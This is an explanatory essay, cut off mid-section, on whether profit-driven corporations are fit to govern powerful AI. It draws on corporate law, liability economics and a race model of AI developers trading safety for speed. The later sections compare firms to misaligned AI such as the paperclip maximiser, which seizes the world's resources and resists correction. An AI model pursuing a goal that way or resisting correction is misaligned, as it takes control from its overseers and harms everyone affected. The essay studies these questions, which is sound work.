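# Are profit-maximising corporations well suited to governing powerful AI?

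## What is a corporation, and what is the dispute about?

A business corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right. It raises money by selling shares, and a board of directors oversees it on the shareholders' behalf. Almost all large firms in market economies are corporations, including the companies behind most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI). An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases its own large AI models, has to decide how much testing a new model needs, who may use it, and when to release it. Critics doubt that an organisation built to earn money for investors should make those decisions. Defenders reply that the combination of profit, competition and law works better than any available alternative.

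### The parts of a corporation

In *Foundations of Corporate Law*, Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) find the same five features in the company law of every major market economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, a board to which the owners delegate management, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality means that the company itself can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Thomson Reuters' *Definition, elements, different types, and professional resources for attorneys* quotes Chief Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who in 1819 described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The main practical effect is to separate the company's assets from its shareholders' assets. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's computers. She cannot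 demand her portion of the computers either; she can only sell her shares to somebody else. This keeps invested money in the company, so it can plan over decades. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has outlined plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. Someone who bought into Anthropic at $83 a share, the price The Irish Times gives for its November 2026 offering, can lose at most $83 a share, however much the company comes to owe. Investors can therefore spread their savings over many firms without watching any of them closely, and firms can raise money more cheaply. The rule is younger than the corporation (California held shareholders personally liable for company debts until 1931), and the reasons for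 it do not apply to everyone it affects. A bank that lends to a company knows about the cap and can charge more interest, but a stranger injured by the company's negligence never agreed to the cap and could not charge for the risk. Armour and colleagues therefore doubt that limited liability towards such victims is necessary to the corporate form, or even socially valuable.

A share normally carries one vote and a proportional claim on the profits. Shareholders receive what remains after the company has paid its employees, suppliers and lenders. But a company's charter, its founding document, can separate voting power from the claim on profits, and technology companies often do this. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, has two classes of share. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class A share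 has one vote, a Class B share has ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Meta also has more than one class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged fellow shareholders to back a proposal that Meta report its voting results by class, because a single total can hide how the holders of ordinary shares voted.

A corporation's shareholders elect its board of directors and can replace them. The board hires and can dismiss the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who hire and direct everyone else. Officers propose and carry out business decisions, while the board approves the large ones and monitors the results. A shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can vote for different directors or sell her shares, but she cannot order an engineer to hold the model back.

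Some companies depart from this scheme. Large German companies must give half the seats on their supervisory boards to employees' representatives, so employees share control with investors. At SpaceX, the board is almost no check on Musk, because he is both chief executive and chairman, and his Class B shares let him choose most of the directors who would have to dismiss him.

Which rules apply to a company depends on its legal home, the state or country where it is registered, even if nobody works there. KSAT's *Companies moving their legal homes to Texas is good PR* (2026) reports that Delaware is the legal home of nearly 70% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Texas has been trying to attract companies from Delaware. When a company moves its legal home, shareholders who sue it must do so under the new state's rules. Scholars have argued for decades over whether this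 competition between states improves or degrades company law. Some argue that it improves the law because investors pay more for shares in well-governed firms, and others that it degrades the law because the people who choose the legal home will favour rules that suit themselves.

### Three terms

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards those one serves. Directors owe this duty, and so do others, such as lawyers. A lawyer who manages an elderly client's savings must read the statements before she signs them (care) and must not put the money into her own brother's restaurant as a favour to him (loyalty).

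An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. When a bar plays loud music until two in the morning, its accounts include the drinks it sold but not the neighbours' lost sleep. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door.

An *agency problem* is the gap between what a principal wants and what the agent acting for it has reason to do. An estate agent on a 1.5% commission earns only £150 more by holding out for an extra £10,000 on a client's house, and so has reason to recommend accepting the current offer.

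Armour and colleagues read most of company law as a response to three agency problems: managers may neglect the shareholders, a controlling shareholder may exploit the others, and shareholders as a group may exploit people who hold contracts with the firm, such as lenders and employees. The bar's neighbours are not on that list. Company law mostly leaves them to other branches of law, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether those branches can protect them. Better company law may not help the neighbours at all, because a rule that makes managers serve shareholders more faithfully protects outsiders only where the shareholders want what the outsiders want.

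### The legal forms of the main AI developers

As of December 2026, the leading US AI developers do not all have the same legal form. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026), describes Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Meta is also an ordinary for-profit company with publicly traded shares, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, listed it as such in July 2025. OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in it elects a majority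 of its board. xAI is now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation that Musk controls.

Two of these companies went public in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private and will list in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A listing brings in many new owners, most of whom have no connection with the company's founders or their aims. Before its new shareholders had made any demands, Anthropic warned prospective buyers against seeing the investment in "purely transactional terms", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would not give in to business pressure.

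### The argument against the corporation

Critics seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put in order, it has four steps.

1. A corporation has one goal that everybody inside it can measure, the financial return to its shareholders. Safety and public trust count only so far as they affect that return.
2. A chain of command carries the goal down to the people who do the work. Shareholders choose directors with the return in mind, directors choose a chief executive, and the chief executive sets the targets, budgets and pay of those who build and test the models. An employee who wants to delay a release has to persuade a superior whom the company rewards for going ahead.
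3. Much of the harm that a powerful model could do falls on outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals break into with the model's help. Those patients bought nothing from the developer and own none of it. If the damage exceeds everything the company has, limited liability stops the bill from reaching the shareholders.
4. The developer therefore collects the gains from an early release and bears only part of the cost of a bad one. It will release too much, too soon, with less testing than a decision-maker who counted every cost would insist on.

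Everyone in a corporation can do their job well and honestly and the result can still be worse than society would choose, so critics blame the structure rather than particular executives. The steps in their argument also depend on one another. If the harm fell mainly on paying customers, they would leave, and the pursuit of profit would itself make the company cautious. If managers had much freedom to pursue other aims, knowing the single goal set at the top would not help us much to predict what people lower down did.

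The developers themselves grant part of the case. Lévesque points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to work for the benefit of humanity, and reads their public commitments as an admission that purely corporate incentives are not enough for a technology with such broad effects. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Paypers. Lévesque goes much further than the developers would, arguing that all of them, whatever their legal form, end up resolving any tension between their mission and financial interest in favour of financial interest, because training and running AI systems costs so much that they can never stop raising money. A single expensive decision in favour of the mission would refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that developers usually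 put financial interest first.

### The case for the corporation

Defenders start from consent. Nobody has to buy from a company, work for it or lend to it, and people generally do so only when they expect to come out ahead. Because shareholders come last in the queue, they profit only if the company has first given all these others what it promised them. On this reasoning profit is a rough sign that a firm has made something people value by more than it cost to make. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on the figures from its prospectus that Lévesque cites, and its customers paid that money by choice. (It also made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same months, so investors were still covering part of the cost.)

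Defenders of profit maximisation agree that companies can harm outsiders, but argue that lawmakers can tax or fine the harm, make companies compensate victims, or ban the riskiest conduct. A company that expects to pay for an accident will look for the cheapest way to prevent one, so the profit motive encourages safety. Defenders also argue that how much risk the public should bear is a political question, which an elected legislature has a better claim to answer than directors chosen by investors. Asking directors to weigh the good of humanity gives them a power that voters never gave them. It may also weaken the one check on them that works, since a manager with several goals can defend almost any decision by citing one of them.

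The alternatives to profit-maximising corporations also have weaknesses. The Soviet state built and ran the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, though it had no shareholders. A government that owned the leading AI developer would also write the rules for it. In a non-profit, as Armour and colleagues define it, nobody holds both the right to control the organisation and the right to its surplus, so nobody who could correct waste or drift from its purpose loses anything personally by letting it continue. A charity also cannot offer investors a return, which is a severe handicap in an industry that spends on this scale.

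Much of this case depends on lawmakers, and even its supporters see a difficulty there. Armour and colleagues, who are evidently sympathetic to the argument from consent, concede that a firm pursuing profit without restraint would try to loosen the rules that make it pay for harm to others. Where companies succeed, they pay too little for the harm they cause, and Armour and colleagues accept that it may then be right to change how companies govern themselves. AI adds a problem of timing, because a fine or a damages claim requires that somebody has understood the harm and that the company can still pay for it. Critics who think legislators can meet both conditions have little left to object to in the corporate form, while defenders who think they cannot have lost the main support for step four's rejection and must rely on the failings of states and charities.

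### Three questions under one name

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. In debates about AI, the phrase is used for three separate claims: that companies put shareholders first, that the law requires them to, and that everyone is better off when they do.

How firms behave is an empirical question that no statute can settle. The evidence is in release dates, safety budgets, test results and the occasions on which a company gave up revenue. A board may try to raise the share price even though no law requires it, or neglect the share price for years because the founder has other interests and holds most of the votes.

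Statutes and court decisions determine what the law demands, and these differ between Delaware, Texas and Germany. Lévesque's charge that developers favour financial interest is about their conduct. It would be at least as serious, and arguably more serious, if their directors were legally free to do otherwise.

Deciding which arrangement would be better requires a comparison, and Armour and colleagues show how easily that question gets confused with questions about the law. They argue that, taken literally, the claim that company law exists to maximise shareholders' returns neither describes current law nor offers an attractive aim for it, since there is little to be said for rules that let shareholders gain $1 by making employees or creditors $2 worse off. They accept only a more modest claim, that focusing on shareholders' returns is generally the best means to the welfare of everyone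 the firm affects. They leave open how far that holds, as an empirical question on which reasonable people differ. For AI, the comparison has to include the other institutions that might govern it. Someone who has shown that a listed company released a model too early still has to show that a ministry, a charity or a company with a different charter would have held it back.

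## When does pursuing profit alone serve society, and when does it fail?

The best-known defence of profit as a company's only goal comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) points out that an executive works for the company's owners, so his job is to run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as he can. If he holds prices down to help fight inflation, or spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires and the company's interest justifies, then shareholders get lower returns, customers pay more, or employees earn less. Friedman calls this a tax, because the executive decides who pays, how much, and how the money is spent, although nobody elected him. Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend it well, since being good at making and selling a product does not qualify him to judge whether a lower price will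 reduce inflation or just move spending elsewhere.

Friedman allows owners to pursue goals other than profit. People may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and a sole proprietor may give up his own returns for any cause he likes. So founders who write a public mission into a company's charter, and investors who buy shares knowing about it, do nothing he condemns. He objects when executives, or a group of activist shareholders, spend other people's money without their agreement.

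All this depends on a condition that Friedman words in two ways. Early in the article, the executive must conform to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". At the end, the company must stay "within the rules of the game", which he explains as open and free competition without deception or fraud. An AI developer that hid bad test results would break both versions. One that openly released a model with a serious danger that no statute covers would satisfy the later version, but might or might not satisfy the earlier one, depending on whether exposing strangers to risk violates ethical custom. Friedman does not elaborate, but his pollution example suggests he would leave the matter to the law.

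Friedman's argument is weaker for AI than for inflation in two respects. His ideal market rests on consent, but a model can harm people who never used it or agreed to the risk. An executive who exposes them to that risk imposes a burden on people who did not elect him, so Friedman's complaint about unelected taxation applies to releasing a risky model as well as to spending on precautions. His point about executives' lack of expertise is also weaker, because a developer's staff usually know more about their unreleased model than any legislator does. A defender can answer that the staff should share what they know and let legislators decide. To people who found politics too slow, Friedman replied that they had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. That is a good reply when voters have considered a proposal and rejected it, but it is less convincing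 when the danger is so new that they have not considered it.

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the financial economist Michael Jensen pointed out that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. An AI developer's board might tell a manager to maximise revenue, safety and public access. Another month of testing would improve safety but reduce revenue, while a free version would widen access but reduce revenue and might make misuse easier. Unless the board says how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, she has no way to decide and the board has no way to judge her. Jensen proposed judging managers by the long-run market value of the whole firm, its debt as well as its shares. In his view, they should treat employees, customers and neighbours well, but only as far as doing so adds to that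 value. He accepted that this rule serves society only where there are no externalities or monopolies, and he left government to deal with both.

Jensen's argument requires a single scoring rule, but the rule need not be money. A board could coherently tell its managers to earn as much as possible while releasing no model that fails a specified test. Market value has the advantage that outsiders measure it every trading day, whereas a company that writes its own safety test can also weaken it. Jensen's argument is therefore strong against a vague list of good purposes, but much weaker against a threshold that someone outside the company can check.

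### Innovators keep little of what they create

New technology seems to have very large beneficial externalities. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) used data on the profits and productivity of US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that firms captured about 2.2% of the value of the innovations they introduced. Most of the rest went to consumers, because rivals copy successful products and competition lowers prices.

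If that share is typical, an invention worth $100 to society earns its inventor $2.20, and a firm interested only in profit will not spend $5 to develop it. Such firms therefore leave some good technology undeveloped. The usual remedies are patents, public research and subsidies. Patents let inventors keep more of the value by keeping prices high, so some people who would have benefited go without. Subsidies avoid that problem, but officials must be able to tell promising projects from hopeless ones.

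Nordhaus's estimate also casts doubt on the claim that a profit-seeking developer will release too much, too soon. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits of $100 billion, and the developer would keep 2.2% of the benefits and pay for 10% of any harm. It would release the model only if it expected less than $22 billion of harm, which is too cautious, because society would gain from a release at any harm below $100 billion. If it kept 20% of the benefits instead, it would release the model even at $199 billion of expected harm. Critics who say that a developer bears only part of the cost therefore also need to show that it keeps a larger share of the benefits than it bears of the harm.

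We cannot infer what share an AI developer keeps from an average over half a century of American business. The reward for inventing something also differs from the reward for being first. A company that releases its product a month before a rival may win customers the rival would otherwise have served, perhaps for years, while the public gains only a month's earlier use. Profit can then reward speed more than speed is worth to society, even in an industry where it rewards invention much less than invention is worth.

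### When dividends cannot repair the damage

Friedman wanted companies to make money and individuals or governments to do good. This works well for charity, because a company can pay out $1 million to its shareholders, who can give the money to causes they choose. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept the argument for charity but deny that it holds generally. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that gunmen have used in mass killings. A shareholder who cares about those killings could spend her dividends on gun control, but it may be far more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. The same activity produces both the profit and the damage, and she cannot easily reverse the damage afterwards.

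Shareholders cannot use their dividends to reverse every decision a company makes about AI. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and shareholders cannot pay to have the copies recalled.

When a company profits by harming others, maximising the market value of its shares may not maximise its shareholders' welfare. Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Polluting gives the company a higher market value but leaves society $10 worse off, since $150 minus $60 is $90. A shareholder who cares somewhat about the damage compares the extra $50 of profit with $60 multiplied by the weight she puts on harm to others. If that weight is more than five-sixths, she votes for the clean option, and directors who maximise market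 value are acting against her wishes.

Investors with strong social concerns would lose money by buying dirty companies and cleaning them up, because they would pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 after the change. An investor who cares only about money can profit by buying a clean company and making it dirty. He can offer $120 for each $100 of shares and announce that if he gains control, he will force out the remaining holders at $110. A small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, $120 is better than $110, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back for $100. So she sells, and so does everyone else, including people who would have voted against the plan. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

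They add that US law has since made this kind of bid difficult. Delaware courts have restricted bidders from buying out the remaining shareholders at a low price, and a defence known as the poison pill in effect forces a bidder to win a vote before taking over. They think the drift may persist anyway, because many directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. The argument also depends on the assumption that people care about damage only when they feel responsible for the decision. In support, the paper cites an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might call. This is suggestive, but far from showing how pension savers would vote.

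Hart and Zingales prefer to let shareholders vote on company policy, since a vote does not favour the dirty option as a takeover does. Friedman would have called this a tax on the shareholders who lose the vote. Hart and Zingales reply that a sole owner could obviously tell directors to pursue more than money, and ask why several owners together should not. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they observe that some shareholders already press companies to act at the expense of market value.

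However, voting fails when one founder holds most of the votes, or when shareholders learn of a danger only after the release. Even a fair and informed vote can fail, because shareholders take harm to others into account only as far as they care about it. In the pollution example, shareholders who gave harm to others half the weight of their own money would be unusually considerate, but they would still choose the dirty option, because half of the $60 harm is less than the $50 they gain.

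### When the company could never pay

Friedman and Jensen both leave it to the government to deal with harm to outsiders, and defenders of profit expect companies to prevent accidents that they would have to pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this expectation fails when the harm could exceed the company's assets. He noted that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

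A hypothetical AI developer has assets of $100 billion and a model that could cause an accident doing $1,000 billion of harm. The chance of the accident is 1% each year, and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut it to 0.5%. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1,000bn | $100bn |
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $10bn | $1bn |
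| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Yearly gain from the safeguard | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $2bn | $2bn |
| Net result | $3bn better off | $1.5bn worse off |

The company declines the safeguard. Even if its directors estimated the risk correctly and expect the courts to enforce every claim, nine-tenths of the possible damage has no effect on their decision, because the company could never pay for it.

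In this example, the company would choose correctly with $400 billion in assets rather than the full $1,000 billion, because the safeguard cuts the risk by half a percentage point and pays for itself once the company has that much to lose. "Assets" here means everything that shareholders would lose in a bankruptcy, including future profits, so a developer with a high market value has more at stake than its bank balance suggests. A company with fewer assets would still buy a cheaper safeguard that cut the risk by as much, but it would skip more expensive ones.

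Shavell distinguishes taking too little care from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose the model is worth $4 billion a year to its users, and the company collects all of it. Even with the safeguard, society would be better off without the model, because the safeguard and the remaining expected harm would together cost $7 billion a year. But the company goes ahead without the safeguard, because its income is $4 billion and its expected bill is only $1 billion.

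The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court expects the company to buy the $2 billion safeguard, buying it removes the whole expected bill of $1 billion, rather than half of it. That saving is still too small to make this company buy the safeguard, but the amount it must have at stake before it would do so falls from $400 billion to $200 billion. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule starts to produce proper care at a lower level of assets. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has even less reason to ask whether it should be running the model at all.

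Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and cover the full loss. If our developer had to insure the full $1,000 billion at a fair price, and the insurer could see whether the safeguard was in place, the premium would be $10 billion a year without it and $5 billion with it. The company would spend $2 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion. If the insurer cannot see the safeguard, the premium is the same either way, and the company no longer has its own assets at risk, so it may take less care than it would have uninsured. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the operators are trained. An AI developer's insurer would have similar difficulty judging whether staff had tested a model thoroughly or just run the standard checks. An insurer with less than $1,000 billion would also be judgment-proof itself,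 because it could not pay the full claim.

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement can do better than insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because it leaves the company's own money at risk. But it also shuts out firms whose activity is worth more than the harm they would be expected to cause, so he concludes that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. In AI, it would also reserve the field for the largest companies.

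Other remedies target the company's owners and managers rather than its assets. Courts can make a parent company or other shareholders pay, which helps if those owners have money and can control what the firm does. Parent companies often have that control, but small shareholders don't. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little to fear from the company's bankruptcy, though Shavell notes that imprisonment is costly for society.

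The most direct solution is for regulators to order the company to install the safeguard. This works however poor the company is, but the regulator has to know which safeguard to require. It also leaves the company with too much reason to run the dangerous activity, because a company that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining expected harm. Shavell thought the weaknesses of each policy were a reason to combine them.

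### When being first matters most

Hart and Zingales show that competition, which is supposed to discipline companies, does not always punish the careful ones. Suppose a product costs $5 to make by a dirty method and $8 by a clean one, and the company can sell ten units. At a market price of $10, choosing the clean method means giving up $30 of profit. If competition pushes the price down to $6, the dirty method earns only $10. The clean method would now lose money, so the cheapest way to be clean is to close down, which means giving up just that $10. Shareholders with a conscience therefore sacrifice less in the tougher market. The result changes when there are two large rivals. If one adopts the clean method and its costs rise, the other may take the whole market and do the damage anyway.

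*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an extreme case in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything.

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. This number is also the probability that its AI, if it wins, causes no disaster.
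3. Safety slows a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. A team that wins safely gets 1. A disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much it minds losing.

Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1. The runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it will accept almost any risk of disaster for a chance to win. The leader's lead allows it a safety level of only 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the runner-up gets half the value of a rival's safe success, and would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win with a very dangerous system. The leader can then raise its safety level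 to 0.6, which lowers the probability of disaster to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's equations, when the maximum capability is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
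| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, because each team is less likely to win with a careful system and so gives up less by cutting safety. The effect can reverse when enmity is very low. If enmity is 0.1, the maximum capability is 1 and teams know only their own capability, adding a third team to two lowers the risk slightly, from 39% to 37.5%. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win.

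Teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about their position, because they then have no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that knows it is just behind does have such a reason, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must respond. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own strength or for everyone to know everything depends on the circumstances. Full information is safer where capability matters little compared with safety and enmity is below 1.

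These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly the one about the prize. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a catastrophe. That preference would be strange in a person but less so in a company that looks only at its accounts, because bankruptcy is worth the same to its shareholders whether it follows a rival's triumph or a disaster. If several developers can sell profitable AI systems side by side, coming second is worth something and the pressure to take risks eases. The model also allows only one choice of safety level, and more safety always means less speed. Real developers release one system after another, can watch what their rivals do, and may lose customers after a small accident. But unlike teams in the model, they don't know exactly how risky their choices are, and one that underestimates the danger will cut safety more than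 the equations predict.

One remedy is to make losing the race less painful, for example by sharing the winner's profits. Investors who own shares in several competing developers already have some reason to want this, since they profit whichever company comes first. But Hart and Zingales warn that managers who serve such investors may avoid wasteful rivalry between firms but may also exploit the firms' joint monopoly power without any formal agreement. Merging the teams would end the race but create the same monopoly problem more openly.

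Developers could also agree on a minimum safety level, but each would gain by secretly going below it, so the agreement needs inspectors. Inspectors can make the agreement easier to trust by confirming that a developer has carried out its tests, but if they reveal how far ahead the developer is, they may start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. With a legal minimum, no company needs to trust its competitors, as long as the law covers all of them. A capable developer operating where the law does not apply would have a better chance of finishing first, because the companies that obey the law have to slow down and it does not.

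## Do firms really behave like optimisers with one goal?

Shavell's calculation and the model of the AI race both assume that a company picks whichever option scores highest on a single measure. Several writers go further and compare corporations to misaligned AI, which pursues a goal its makers or the public did not want. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and eventually takes over the world's resources to do so. If corporations resemble this AI, then letting them govern powerful AI means putting one misaligned optimiser in charge of another.

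### Corporations as "slow AI"

In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs that have existed for centuries. He pointed out that companies have goals and replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. Each company has an overt goal, such as selling cars or beer, but it also needs to make money, because otherwise it goes bust or gets bought by a bigger company. Companies usually make money by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when car makers pay lobbyists to get laws that favour cars over buses and trams.

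Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, made a similar argument in the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang finds it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. He calls the ability to ask that question insight, and argues that corporations lack it too. The people who run them have it, but markets do not reward them for using it.

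Stross and Chiang disagree about how differently a company's leaders could behave, although Boing Boing (2017) reported them as holding the same view. Chiang wants companies to have a "wake-up call", which assumes that their leaders could choose to behave differently. On Stross's account, a company whose leaders became too generous would be displaced by a less generous one.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applied the comparison to AI policy in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). He argued that human control of corporations often fails because the people in control have "the same reward function as the machine", since companies pay executives and directors partly in stock options. He also predicted that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that build them.

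The law scholar Paul Weitzel draws a more hopeful lesson in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (2024). He argues that corporate theorists have worked on the alignment problem for a century under other names. They discuss whether an agent serves its principal as a matter of agency costs, and whether it serves society as a matter of corporate purpose. Weitzel borrows one of their solutions, a governance structure with several tiers, and reports that AI systems organised this way performed better and were easier to control than a single AI agent.

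For the comparison to hold in its strong form, a corporation would need three properties of the paperclip machine:

- **A stable goal.** It pursues the same thing from year to year, whoever works there.
- **A strong search for means.** It looks for the most effective way to reach the goal, including ways its overseers never thought of.
- **Resistance to correction.** It acts to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off.

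### Do companies have a stable goal?

Stross says that companies maximise revenue, but also that Musk's companies maximise the return to shareholders, which is a different goal. If an AI developer charges $20 for a subscription that costs $25 to provide, each new customer increases its revenue but loses it money. Its share price may still rise if investors expect the cost to fall.

In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, Rajan, Ramella and Zingales used software to identify the goals in shareholder letters from the 150 largest US companies between 1955 and 2020. The average rose from less than one goal per company to more than seven, and almost all the companies now announce social and environmental goals. These letters are weak evidence of conduct, since announcing a goal is easy. Pay schemes can also mislead. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet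 (2026) argue that a company with a genuine mission may reward profit heavily to balance a manager who already cares about the mission.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March instead described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. Their bargaining produces separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. These targets can conflict, and the company deals with them one at a time. Such an AI developer might rush out a model in spring because sales are behind, then spend the summer on safety because the model caused embarrassment. It could do this without ever deciding how many sales it would give up for safety. Jensen would call that bad management, but companies may still behave this way.

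A blog post, *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, gives an example of how far an executive's interests can diverge from her company's. The executive owns 1% of the company. If she leads a project that makes the company 1% more valuable, she gains 0.01% of its original value. If she instead takes over a colleague's 1% stake through office politics that destroys 1% of the company's value, she gains 0.98%, or 98 times as much. The numbers are invented, and executives can rarely seize each other's shares, but they can compete for budgets and promotions in a similar way.

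It is not obvious that a coalition like this has goals of its own at all. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), say that an agent needs beliefs about the world, aims, and the capacity to act on both. A group has to build its beliefs and aims out of its members' views, and majority voting can fail to do this consistently. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model early only if the tests are good enough and waiting would lose the market. Its three directors disagree:

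| | Are the tests good enough? | Would waiting lose the market? | Release early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and then follows its policy, it will release the model, although two of the three directors oppose the release. It will wait if the directors vote only on the release, even though majorities accept both reasons for going ahead. To act consistently, the company sometimes has to adopt a position that most of its directors reject. So List and Pettit give some support to the idea that a company can have aims distinct from those of its members. But an agent in their sense, which could also be a court or a charity, can have many aims and pursue all of them moderately.

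### Do companies search for the best option?

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, thought that people usually lack the time and information to find the best option. They decide what would be good enough and stop searching when they find it, which he called *satisficing*. An AI developer could test a hundred subscription prices, but it might just charge $20 because its rivals do and the income meets its target. People raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find.

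O'Reilly recommends satisficing as a model for AI design, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling him that humans already do it. This is in tension with his claim that corporations run by humans maximise profit. If Simon was right about how people in organisations decide, companies already work partly in the way O'Reilly recommends for AI.

Some recent evidence fits Simon's account. *AlphaManager*, a machine learning system for corporate finance, recommends decisions that do significantly better than the ones managers of US public companies made. Nobody can rerun a company's history, so the comparison depends on the system's own predictions of what would have happened. Still, if those predictions are even roughly right, managers could have made their companies much more money.

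A satisficing company is not necessarily careful. Cyert and March noticed that successful companies build up slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to keep the coalition together. When results fall below target, a company looks for savings, often in activities such as research, whose contribution to its main goals is hard to calculate. The value of safety testing is also hard to calculate, because its main benefit is accidents that do not happen. A developer that meets its sales target may fund months of testing that a strict profit-maximiser would refuse, then cut it after a bad quarter.

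Companies can also optimise a narrow measure very hard while searching only weakly for a good overall strategy. For example, a social media company can use software to find the posts that attract the most clicks. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* suggests that fairly clickable posts may be good for such a company while maximally clickable ones damage it. In that case the company is optimising, but not in a way that serves even its shareholders.

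### What can managers' decisions reveal about their goals?

Economists usually assume that managers have a particular goal, such as maximising the firm's value, and then check whether their decisions fit it. In *AI in Corporate Governance*, Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner (2025) tried to infer the goal from the decisions. According to *Predicting the unpredictable* (2026), an account from HEC Lausanne, the business school where Nikolov teaches, the researchers used decades of data on the investment and financial policies of publicly traded US firms. They also used data on chief executives' pay and on ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance performance.

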